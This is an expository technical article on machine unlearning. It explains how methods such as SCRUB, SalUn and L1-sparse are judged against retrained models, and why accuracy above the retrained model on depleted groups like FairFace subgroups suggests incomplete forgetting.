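# Incomplete forgetting in machine unlearning and retraining as the reference for judging it

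## What unlearning is and how it is scored against retraining

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. It is often needed when people ask for their data to be removed. For example, UK Biobank, a research collection with the genetic and medical records of half a million people, lets participants withdraw at any time. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email in which UK Biobank told one of them that some participants had asked researchers to stop using their data. A laboratory can quickly delete those participants' rows from a file, but it may have already used them, among thousands of others, to train a model that diagnoses a disease. The model's parameters depend on all the patients together, so there is no separate set of parameters to delete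 for those who left.

The *forget set*, $F$, contains the training examples whose influence must be removed. The rest of the training data $D$ is the *retained set*, $R = D \setminus F$. The *original model* is trained on all of $D$. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on $R$ alone, using the same procedure. An unlearning method modifies the original model to produce the *unlearned model*. Because the retrained model is not trained on the forget set, most researchers treat it as the "gold standard" and judge an unlearned model by how closely it resembles the retrained one.

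Unlearning methods also aim to avoid retraining, because large models can take weeks to train and every new request would mean training again. The difference in time is large even for a small model. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It compared retraining with fine-tuning, which here means training the original model a little longer on the retained set in the hope that it forgets the rest. Retraining without a tenth of the photographs took about 42 minutes, while fine-tuning took a little over two. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition to remove people's photographs from a model that guesses age from faces. The rules allowed each method roughly a fifth of the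 time that retraining needs.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* introduced both the name "machine unlearning" and the comparison with retraining. They measured completeness, which they defined as the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction. An error that both systems make counts as agreement, so the target was already the retrained system, including its faults.

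One of their cases shows what perfect removal looks like. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which is little more than a set of counts. If $N_L$ training programs carry the label "malicious" and $N_{jL}$ of those contain a certain feature $j$, the model stores the ratio $N_{jL}/N_L$. To forget one malicious program with that feature, Cao and Yang subtract it from both counts and get

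$$\frac{N_{jL}-1}{N_L-1},$$

which is the number retraining would have produced. The subtraction took under a second, against more than a day for retraining.

A neural network has no such counts to correct. It also has no single retrained version, because training starts from random weights and runs through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end in two different models. Cao and Yang dealt with this by accepting any unlearned system that agreed with one of the possible retrained systems. Ginart and colleagues tightened the requirement to cover the whole spread of outcomes. Write $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, both possibly random. Then $\theta_r = A(R)$ is the retrained model and $\theta_u = U(A(D), D, F)$ the unlearned one. *Exact unlearning* means that the two are equal in distribution:

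$$\theta_u \overset{d}{=} \theta_r .$$

Unlearning must be as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Ginart and colleagues stated this requirement for deleting one example at a time, and *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) still uses that form. The requirement extends naturally to a whole forget set.

Any learning algorithm can satisfy this definition simply by retraining without the deleted record, so the only difficulty is doing it with less computation. The definition also doesn't guarantee privacy in general. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a procedure that publishes its whole dataset could support exact deletion, as long as it publishes what it would have published without the deleted record.

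For neural networks, Triantafillou and colleagues know of no way to unlearn exactly except to retrain the model or parts of it. An engineer can split the data among several sub-models and retrain only those that saw a deleted example. But if the forget set includes examples from every sub-model's data, all of them must be retrained and the split saves no computation.

*Approximate unlearning* relaxes equality to closeness. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the general form: choose a distance between distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and require

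$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u),\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_r)\big) \le \tau ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of a random model. The distance may compare parameters or it may compare behaviour, such as outputs on a set of inputs. Yoon and colleagues regard several choices as reasonable so long as the reference remains retraining on the retained set, though other researchers deny that equivalence to retraining can define or prove forgetting at all.

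The best-known choice of distance comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, who adapted it from differential privacy, a guarantee that a model hardly depends on any one training example. An unlearning procedure meets the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta$$

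$$\Pr[\theta_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in S] + \delta .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. For example, $S$ could be the set of all models that give the right diagnosis for one withdrawn patient with more than 99% confidence. If 10% of retraining runs end in such a model, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, between about 8% and 12% of unlearning runs must do so too. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

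Unlearned parameters can lie near the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training, so checking the distance between them is not enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own feature, and hence its own weight. Training without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero. If an approximate method shrinks the weight to 0.001 instead, anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training, enough to mask the small residue that their removal step leaves behind.

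Triantafillou and colleagues read the same inequalities as a limit on a guessing game. An examiner receives one model and has to say whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition the examiner's two error rates must satisfy

$$\mathrm{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} \ge 1-\delta ,$$

and the same with the two rates exchanged. FPR is the rate at which the examiner takes unlearned models for retrained ones, and FNR the rate of the opposite mistake. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the two rates add up to at least one, which is no better than tossing a coin. With $\varepsilon = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an examiner who errs equally often in both directions can get the error down to 25% and no further.

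This suggests scoring a method directly by building many unlearned and many retrained models, having the best available attack try to tell them apart, and computing $\varepsilon$ from its errors. The competition did this, but it takes a lot of compute, and theory generally gives no value of $\varepsilon$ to use instead for approximate methods on neural networks. Most papers retrain only a few models and compare a handful of summary numbers.

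### What the accuracies should come to

Three of those numbers are plain accuracies. For a model $f_\theta$ and any set $E$ of labelled examples,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_E(\theta) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E} \mathbf{1}\,[f_\theta(x) = y],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *Retained accuracy* takes $E$ to be the retained set, *forget accuracy* takes the forget set, and *test accuracy* takes a test set that no model saw in training.

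Papers define "UA", for unlearning accuracy, in two ways. Jia and colleagues and *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) define it as one minus forget accuracy. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean forget accuracy itself. A UA of 5 therefore means the model gets 95% of the forget set correct under the first definition and 5% under the second. All figures below are forget accuracy, converted where necessary.

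Forget accuracy should match that of a retrained model, which for most deletion requests is well above zero. Suppose that 100 people each withdraw one photograph from the training data of a classifier that sorts pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes. The original model classifies 99 of the 100 correctly. A model retrained without them classifies 90 correctly, because it has learned from similar pictures taken by other people, so the target is 90. An unlearned model that still gets 99 right behaves as if it had been trained on the withdrawn photographs. One that gets 40 right also misses the target, because its much lower accuracy on these photographs distinguishes it from a retrained model.

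A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so it should classify that set about as accurately as the test set. The measured values are consistent with this. When Jia and colleagues retrained a model without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 94.6% of the forget set and 94.4% of the test set. When Fan and colleagues removed a random half, the figures were 92.1% and 91.7%.

Removing an entire class is a different task. If a model trains on no pictures of aeroplanes, it has no reason ever to answer "aeroplane", and its accuracy on the deleted aeroplanes is zero. Here the target really is at or near zero. The results of Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in per cent, show how far the two tasks lie apart:

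| | Random tenth, retrained | Random tenth, fine-tuned | Whole class, retrained | Whole class, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.6 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Retained accuracy | 100.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Test accuracy | 94.4 | 90.1 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Forget examples judged non-members | 13.1 | 15.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 |

For whole-class removal, the test set leaves out the deleted class. Fine-tuning comes within 1.5 percentage points of the target forget accuracy when the deleted examples are scattered, but misses it by 77 points when they make up a whole class. Even the close match for scattered examples is fragile. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 after removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, but their model kept a forget accuracy of 99.4%, presumably because they chose other settings. Their retrained model had a forget accuracy of 94.8%, almost the same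 as the one Jia and colleagues retrained.

A method can also match retraining on one metric and fall far short on another. In a whole-class comparison on CIFAR-10 in *SEMU* (2025), gradient ascent, which updates the model to increase its loss on the forget set, lowered forget accuracy to 0.1%, almost the same as retraining. But retained accuracy fell to 39%, against 100% for retraining. Papers therefore report several metrics together.

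The last row of the table comes from a *membership inference attack*, a test that guesses whether an example was in a model's training data. In the simple version that these papers use, the evaluator trains a small classifier to separate retained examples, which are members, from held-out examples, which are not. De Min and colleagues feed it the model's loss on each example, while Jia and colleagues use the model's confidence. The evaluator then runs the classifier on the forget set and reports

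$$\text{attack score} = \frac{\text{forget examples judged non-members}}{|F|}.$$

A higher score suggests that fewer traces remain, but the target is again the retrained model's score, which can be low for scattered examples. The attack judged only 13.1% of the forget set to be non-members of the retrained model's training data, although none of them were members. Such an attack has trouble telling members from non-members when a model is nearly as confident on new pictures as on old ones.

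### Deletions that fall on one group

Removing data at random is convenient for experiments, but it poorly reflects who asks for deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen argue that we should not expect requests to be uniformly random, because they depend on people's wishes, their social circles and the data itself. De Min and colleagues cite earlier work in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to ask for deletion, and they study an extreme case in which the whole forget set comes from one group.

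A *group* here is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as blond hair and male. A *minority group* is a combination that is rare in the training data. The *deletion share* is the fraction of the group's training examples that go into the forget set; De Min and colleagues try 10%, 50% and 90%. Their main experiments use three image datasets:

- CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The model decides whether the person is blond, the attribute is gender, and the forget set comes from blond men, who make up about 0.8% of the training images.
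- Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and the model separates waterbirds from landbirds. The forget set comes from waterbirds on land, of which the training data hold only 56 among 4,795 images.
- FairFace contains faces with labels for age and ethnicity, and the model predicts the age bracket. The forget set comes from African Americans aged 20 to 29, a group that De Min and colleagues count among the larger ones, not among the minorities.

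The Waterbirds results need some caution, if only because the forget set is small. At a deletion share of 10%, it has five pictures, so one changed answer moves forget accuracy by 20 points.

Removing part of a group differs from removing scattered examples or a whole class. The label and some of the group's examples remain, but the group makes up a smaller share of the data, so the forget accuracy that an unlearned model should match changes too. With half the blond men deleted from CelebA, forget accuracy was 41.9% for the original model and 31.3% for the retrained one, a target that an evaluator could not have worked out from the original model alone.

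Forget accuracy covers only the deleted pictures. To see what happens to everyone else in the group, De Min and colleagues add *group accuracy*. If $T_g$ is the part of the test set that belongs to group $g$, then

$$\text{group accuracy} = \mathrm{Acc}_{T_g}(\theta).$$

A retrained model was trained on neither the forget set nor $T_g$, and both contain pictures of the same kind of person, so its accuracies on the two should be close. On FairFace, at a deletion share of 50%, they were 57.8% and 58.7%. The original model, which was trained on the forget set, scored 79.0% and 71.2%.

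They also report *equalized odds*, which measures how much a model's answers depend on the attribute once the true label is fixed. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $A$ now for the attribute, each taking the value 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{EO} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y=0}^{1}\Big|\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=y, A=0) - \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=y, A=1)\Big| .$$

A score of zero means no dependence. The original CelebA model scored 24.2 out of 100, almost entirely because it recognised blond women as blond 45.3 points more often than blond men. Among people who are not blond, the difference between men and women was about 3 points. FairFace has more than two ages and ethnicities, so De Min and colleagues code the forget set's age bracket and ethnicity as 1 and all others as 0.

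### One number for all of it

Six metrics per method make a ranking awkward, so these papers average them. Jia and colleagues and Fan and colleagues report the mean absolute difference from the retrained model, where lower is better. De Min and colleagues subtract that mean from 100, so that higher is better, and this form is the *average-gap score*. With $M$ for the set of metrics and $K$ for the number of repeated runs,

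$$\text{average-gap score} = 100 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,m(\theta_u^{k}) - m(\theta_r^{k})\,\big| .$$

SalUn, developed by Fan and colleagues, gives the forget set random wrong labels and fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for that set. When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, SalUn differed from retraining by 2.39, 0.38, 0.33 and 1.51 points on the four measures. The average difference is 1.15, or 98.85 on the scale that subtracts it from 100.

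The formula takes the absolute value of each run's gap before averaging, so the reported gap can be larger than the difference between the mean accuracies. On CelebA, De Min and colleagues compared a version of SalUn that samples the depleted group more often with *reweighted retraining*, which also samples that group more often to restore its original share. Mean forget accuracy was 42.9% for SalUn and 39.7% for the reference, a difference of 3.2 points, but the reported gap is 8.2 because individual runs fell well above and well below the reference. The six gaps were 0.2 for retained accuracy, 8.2 for forget accuracy, 0.1 for test accuracy, 2.0 for the attack score, 3.4 for equalized odds and 9.8 for group accuracy. The resulting score is about 96.

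The average weights all six equally, and retained and test accuracy barely change when the forget set is a small part of the data. A model can therefore score in the high nineties despite a gap of ten points for the one group that the deletions affected. On FairFace, several unlearned models scored 97 or more but had higher forget accuracy than plain retraining produced, which De Min and colleagues interpret as a sign of partial removal.

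## The view that accuracy above the retrained model means incomplete forgetting

Some people read the FairFace results as partial removal. A retrained model learns only from the retained set, so its forget accuracy is the level a model can reach on the deleted examples without training on them. If an unlearned model, whose original training included the forget set, does better, they conclude that the extra accuracy comes from that set and that the method hasn't fully removed its influence. In the earlier example of 100 withdrawn photographs, where the target was 90, if an unlearned model got 96 right, they would attribute the extra six to training on those photographs.

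Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, state the idea for a single example. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct label $y$ of a deleted example $x$. The model has *under-forgotten* the example if

$$p_{\theta_u}(y\mid x) > p_{\theta_r}(y\mid x) + \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. It has *over-forgotten* the example if its probability is more than $\tau$ below the retrained model's. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) sets a similar target for accuracy, which should ideally fall to the level of a model that never trained on the data.

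*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji et al., 2023) applies this standard only when the aim is privacy. An engineer who wants to remove a harmful bias may prefer a model that gets every deleted example wrong. When people withdraw their photographs, though, the model's error on them should be only as high as retraining would make it, because a higher error could reveal that the photographs were deleted.

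### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the retrained model's accuracy shows how much a model can learn from the retained set. For this, the unlearned and retrained models should have had the same training apart from the forget set, which is only nearly true in the experiments of De Min and colleagues. The original and retrained models each train for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and the unlearning methods then train the original model for up to 10 more. An unlearned model may therefore have made 40 passes through the retained set, compared with 30 for the retrained model.

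This view also assumes that the extra accuracy can only come from the forget set. That is harder to guarantee, because each unlearning method has its own loss function and settings, which could also raise a group's accuracy. With half of the African Americans aged 20 to 29 deleted from FairFace, De Min and colleagues' method, MIU, had a forget accuracy of 74.7%, against 57.8% for retraining. Although they hold this view, they attribute the excess to a part of MIU that restores the original model's performance on each group, and they deny that it shows poor unlearning.

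Leftover influence can only show up as extra accuracy if training on an example makes a model better at classifying it. Yu and colleagues argue that it does. If $\theta_r$ is a model trained without one example $(x,y)$, and all else is equal, then

$$p_{\theta_o}(y\mid x) \ge p_{\theta_r}(y\mid x).$$

They say that this "generally holds". That is about as strong a claim as one can make for neural networks, because two training runs with different random seeds can reverse the order for a single picture. If it holds, the model's confidence in a deleted example should fall during unlearning from the original model's level to the retrained model's, and the method should stop there.

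Accuracy above the retrained model's may be a sign that some of the deleted data's influence remains, but a model can match the retrained model's accuracy and still keep some of that influence. In Guo and colleagues' linear model, the leftover weight of 0.001 might not change any answers, but it still reveals the deleted example.

Evaluators who test unseen people from the same group also assume that the deleted photographs helped the model classify other members of the group, so that any remaining influence of those photographs raises group accuracy too. This is plausible, because a classifier learns to recognise blond men from all the blond men in its training data. But this also makes group accuracy less direct evidence than forget accuracy, because the model can learn much the same thing from the photographs of blond men that stay in the training data.

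### The FairFace result

In a paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, De Min and colleagues compared three existing unlearning methods, SCRUB, SalUn and L1-sparse, with retraining and with MIU. All the image classifiers, including the retrained model, are ResNet-18 networks that start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet therefore can't explain why an unlearned model does better than the retrained one. De Min and colleagues tuned each method's settings, gave every method the same forget sets and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

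In an appendix they delete images from several groups instead of one, to compare small groups with large ones. For FairFace they chose two groups that they call minorities, Middle Easterns over 70 and Caucasians aged 60 to 69. They also chose two that they call majorities, African Americans aged 20 to 29 and Southeast Asians aged 30 to 39. At a deletion share of 90%, SCRUB had an accuracy of 56.25% on the minority groups. SalUn came second with 38.54%, and retraining left only 31.25%. (The paper states the 90% share next to the SCRUB and SalUn figures but does not repeat it for retraining. The comparison only makes sense if the share is the same.)

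SCRUB protected two small groups from a large loss of accuracy, but De Min and colleagues suspect that it did so because it failed to unlearn the forget set effectively. They point to its 25-point lead over retraining, since in their view a method keeps more of a group's accuracy when it has unlearned less of the forget set.

In support they cite an earlier section of their paper, which describes higher forget accuracy than retraining as "partial scrubbing". But that section concerns African Americans aged 20 to 29, at a deletion share of 50%. It also doesn't single out SCRUB. All four methods had higher forget accuracy than retraining when they did not compensate for the group's smaller share of the data, and SCRUB had the smallest excess:

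| Method | Forget accuracy | Excess over retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 57.8 | – |
| SCRUB | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| SalUn | 66.6 | 8.8 |
| L1-sparse | 74.1 | 16.3 |
| MIU | 74.7 | 16.9 |

The earlier section therefore shows that the unlearning methods can leave too much accuracy on FairFace, but not that SCRUB did so for the minority groups. The evidence for that is the 56.25% figure, which measures accuracy on the group, not on the deleted faces. The figure may also be based on few people, since all three percentages are exact multiples of 1/96, as they would be if each of three runs had 32 test faces.

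### How the three methods can stop short

The way the methods work makes partial removal a more convincing explanation. All three start from the original weights, which already contain the influence of the forget set, and train for at most a third as long as a retrained model. They also train on the retained set to preserve the model's other abilities, which can work against forgetting.

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, keeps a fixed copy of the original model, the "teacher", and trains a second copy, the "student". It measures how far their answers to an image $x$ differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

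$$d(x;\theta_u)=\sum_c p_{\theta_o}(c\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_o}(c\mid x)}{p_{\theta_u}(c\mid x)} ,$$

where the sum runs over the possible labels $c$. The student is trained to minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} d(x;\theta_u)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell\big(f_{\theta_u}(x),y\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F} d(x;\theta_u).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The engineer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's on the retained set, and the second trains the student to classify that set correctly. The third has a minus sign, so it pushes the student's answers on the forget set away from the teacher's.

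Kurmanji and colleagues found that training on all three terms at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set to increase the divergence and a pass through the retained set to repair the damage. It ends with several more passes through the retained set. In the version that De Min and colleagues ran, the forgetting passes stopped after three, five or seven of the ten epochs.

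This loss does not refer to a retrained model. Its third term rewards any distance from the original answers, so the amount of forgetting depends on how long the forgetting passes continue and how much the later training reverses. The student and the teacher give identical answers at the start, so the gradient of the divergence is zero and grows only after something else has made their answers differ. The last three to seven epochs train only on retained images, including the remaining faces from the depleted group and many similar ones, which could restore some accuracy on the deleted faces.

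SalUn changes only some of the weights. Fan and colleagues first calculate how strongly each weight affects the original model's loss on the forget set, and select those above a threshold $t$:

$$m=\mathbf{1}\Big(\big|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_F(\theta_o)\big|\ge t\Big),\qquad \theta_u=\theta_o+m\odot\Delta\theta .$$

The mask $m$ is one for selected weights and zero for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes. Fan and colleagues found that the median works well as a threshold, which selects half the weights. SalUn then trains those weights to minimise

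$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F,\;y'\neq y}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_u}(x),y')\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_u}(x),y)\big],$$

where $y'$ is a random wrong label. The other half of the weights keep exactly the values that they reached when the forget set was in the training data. The two terms also conflict when deleted and retained pictures look alike. The first trains the model to call a deleted portrait of a blond man "not blond", and the second trains it to call a similar portrait "blond".

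Which term is larger seems to depend on the forget set. Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, and varied how evenly the deletions were spread across them. When the deletions were even, SalUn's forget accuracy was 56.9%, against 59.1% for retraining. At a moderately uneven setting it was 21.8% against 19.3%, and at the most uneven 4.8% against 1.8%. SalUn thus went from forgetting slightly too much to slightly too little. The retrained model's accuracy presumably fell so low because the classes that supplied most of the deletions had almost no pictures left.

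L1-sparse, from Jia and colleagues, doesn't train on the forget set at all. It fine-tunes the original model on the retained set and adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\gamma_t\|\theta\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The penalty drives unimportant weights towards zero. The method relies on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old data when they train on other data. In the version that De Min and colleagues used, the penalty falls steadily over the ten epochs, $\gamma_t=(1-t/T)\gamma$, where $t$ is the current epoch and $T$ the total number.

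Jia and colleagues had tried other penalty schedules for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. A constant penalty lowered forget accuracy to 93.4%, below the 94.6% for retraining, but test accuracy fell to 87.3%, about seven points below retraining. A growing penalty left forget accuracy at 96.2%. A falling penalty brought it to 94.7%, almost the same as retraining, and test accuracy recovered to 91.3%.

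Such a close match may depend on the task. The original model already classifies nearly all the retained pictures correctly, so further training on them is likely to change it little, and the penalty does not target the influence of the forget set. When Fan and colleagues deleted half of CIFAR-10 at random, L1-sparse had a forget accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 92.1% for retraining. They also tested image generators that were supposed to forget aeroplanes. The retrained generator produced unrelated images when asked for an aeroplane, whereas they wrote that fine-tuning and L1-sparse "under-forget".

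The most extreme case comes from Yu and colleagues, who deleted a tenth of Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, with the deletions concentrated in a few classes. The retrained model classified 25.6% of the forget set correctly, and L1-sparse 96.3%. L1-sparse was about as accurate on the retained set (95.5%) but much less accurate on test images (55.2%). Its accuracy on the forget set is hard to explain except by training on those pictures, so the argument from excess accuracy looks sound here. SCRUB's result on FairFace's minority groups is less clear, partly because De Min and colleagues report accuracy on faces that no model had trained on.

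### Why small groups reveal the failure

An evaluator can detect leftover accuracy only if retraining would have lowered accuracy. In one experiment on CelebA, De Min and colleagues deleted photographs of blond men and non-blonde women together. The share of blond men in the training images fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and the retrained model's accuracy on them fell by about 20 points. The share of non-blonde women fell from 44% to 7%, but accuracy on them changed little. Their remaining share was still almost nine times the share blond men had before the deletions.

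A method that did nothing would look nearly perfect on non-blonde women, because the original and retrained models perform almost equally well on them. On blond men, its accuracy would differ from the retrained model's by about 20 points. An evaluator who looked only at the larger group could therefore barely distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

Random forget sets have a similar weakness, since they contain few examples of anything rare. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measures this in language models by comparing a random forget set with one of equal size made up of the samples with the least frequent personal information. If the privacy risk after unlearning is much higher for the second set, tests on random data have made the method look safer than it is for minorities.

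Research on memorisation suggests another reason why rare examples may be hard to remove. In a theory published in 2020, Vitaly Feldman showed that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a classifier has to memorise some of their labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use Feldman's score for how much a model memorises example $i$:

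$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{\theta\sim A(D)}\big[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{\theta\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}\big[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

The first probability is how often models classify the example correctly when they train on it, and the second is how often they do so when they don't. If 80% of models get a portrait right after training on it, and 30% without it, its score is 0.5. The score compares original and retrained models on one deleted example. A score near zero means the original model already behaves like a retrained one on that example, while a high score means an unlearning method has to change the model's behavior more.

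Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They built forget sets from the 3,000 examples with the lowest memorisation scores, the 3,000 with the highest, and the 3,000 closest to 0.5. They then scored each method by

$$\big(1-\Delta_F\big)\big(1-\Delta_R\big)\big(1-\Delta_T\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy from the retrained model, as a fraction, on the forget set, the retained set or the test set. Most methods scored worse on more heavily memorised examples. SalUn was an exception and did better on them. Its wrong labels lower forget accuracy a great deal, which is what retraining does to memorised examples. For examples that a retrained model still gets right, the same treatment goes too far.

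Memorisation of individual faces probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy when a group is depleted. The memorisation score measures the effect of removing one example while all the others stay. For African Americans aged 20 to 29 in FairFace, retraining without a tenth of the group lowered forget accuracy by 7.5 points, and retraining without nine-tenths lowered it by 39 points. The models seem unlikely to have memorised the faces in the larger forget set five times as strongly. Most of the additional loss must come from having fewer similar faces left to learn from.

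Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, even conclude that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier. They study a method that lowers the loss on retained examples while raising it on deleted ones, as SCRUB and many others roughly do. Measure the parameters $w$ from the point where original training ended. Close to that point, one step is approximately

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\big[(1-\alpha)\,\bar H_R\,w_k-\alpha\,\bar H_F\,w_k\big],$$

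where $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ is now the weight given to forgetting, and $\bar H_R$ and $\bar H_F$ describe how the loss curves on batches of retained and deleted examples. If the loss curves in the same directions for both, the two terms largely cancel and the parameters stay near their starting point. In noisier data, where the model has to memorise more details that only one example has, the directions differ more and the parameters can escape. Chang and Khanna prove this for a small two-layer network with artificial data.

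Both findings can be true because Chang and Khanna ask whether a method can leave the original solution at all, while Zhao and colleagues ask how close it comes to retraining. A model can move far from where it started without ending up near a retrained one. The cancellation offers another reason why a method might stop short on a group, namely that the deleted faces closely resemble retained ones.

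### How much of the lost accuracy remains

For African Americans aged 20 to 29, De Min and colleagues report forget accuracy at all three deletion shares. These figures are for the methods without any adjustment for the depleted group:

| Deletion share | Original | Retrained | L1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
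| 90% | 77.5 | 38.5 | 57.1 | 46.5 | 52.7 |

At the 90% share, retraining lowers forget accuracy from 77.5% to 38.5%, a loss of 39 points. SCRUB lowers it only to 52.7%, which is 14.2 points above retraining. As a fraction of the loss, SCRUB therefore keeps

$$\frac{52.7-38.5}{77.5-38.5}=\frac{14.2}{39.0}\approx 36\%.$$

De Min and colleagues do not report this fraction, but it follows from their averages. The same calculation gives 48% for L1-sparse and 21% for SalUn. The fractions are rough, since SCRUB's forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over the three runs. They also measure only how much of the drop in accuracy is missing, not how much information about the deleted faces remains. But they do show how large the excess is relative to the drop that retraining causes. At the 10% share, SCRUB's excess of 7 points was almost all the accuracy that retraining would have removed,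 while at the 90% share its excess of 14 points was about a third.

At the 90% share, SCRUB's accuracy on the retained set fell to 60.2%, compared with 66.0% for the original model and 67.3% for the retrained one. SCRUB had changed the model enough to do damage elsewhere, so too little training does not fully explain its excess forget accuracy. SCRUB can also fall below the retrained model. With 90% of the waterbirds on land deleted from Waterbirds, its forget accuracy was 30.7%, compared with 41.3% for retraining. These results fit a loss function that pushes the model away from its original answers but has no retrained model to aim for, so forget accuracy can end up above or below that of retraining.

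An engineer who wants to avoid retraining doesn't know the target. Kurmanji and colleagues suggest estimating it with an optional step they call rewinding. The engineer saves a copy of the model after every epoch, measures the final model's error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set, and then returns to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Yu and colleagues use a similar substitute during training. They compare the model's confidence in each deleted example with its current confidence in unseen examples of the same class, and use the comparison to adjust how strongly they push the model to forget.

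Both substitutes rely on a model that may still be influenced by the forget set, and that influence can also raise its accuracy on unseen examples. At the 90% share on FairFace, SCRUB correctly classified 48.7% of unseen faces from the group, compared with 37.1% for retraining. An engineer who used 48.7% as the target would conclude that SCRUB's forget accuracy of 52.7% was only 4 points too high, although it was 14.2 points above the forget accuracy from actual retraining.

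## The view that average scores cannot show a match with retraining

Some researchers accept retraining as the right reference but doubt that a few averages can show that an unlearned model matches a retrained one. The average-gap score averages over metrics, so several small gaps can offset a large one, and each metric averages over people. A retrained and an unlearned model might each classify 58 of 100 deleted faces correctly, but not the same 58. The unlearned model might also be far too confident about the few faces it had memorised.

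### How a large gap shrinks in the average

De Min and colleagues deleted half of the images of African Americans aged 20 to 29 from FairFace and gave L1-sparse an average-gap score of 98.3. The score compares L1-sparse with reweighted retraining, although this version of L1-sparse did not compensate for the group's smaller share of the data. Yet L1-sparse reduced accuracy on the deleted images by less than a quarter as much as plain retraining did.

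The published means are enough to recompute the score against plain retraining:

| Metric | L1-sparse | Plain retraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy | 64.0 | 66.8 | 2.8 |
| Forget accuracy | 74.1 | 57.8 | 16.3 |
| Test accuracy | 56.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 |
| Attack score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Equalized odds | 6.1 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Group accuracy | 69.4 | 58.7 | 10.7 |

$$100-\frac{2.8+16.3+0.4+0.7+3.1+10.7}{6}=100-\frac{34.0}{6}\approx 94.3 .$$

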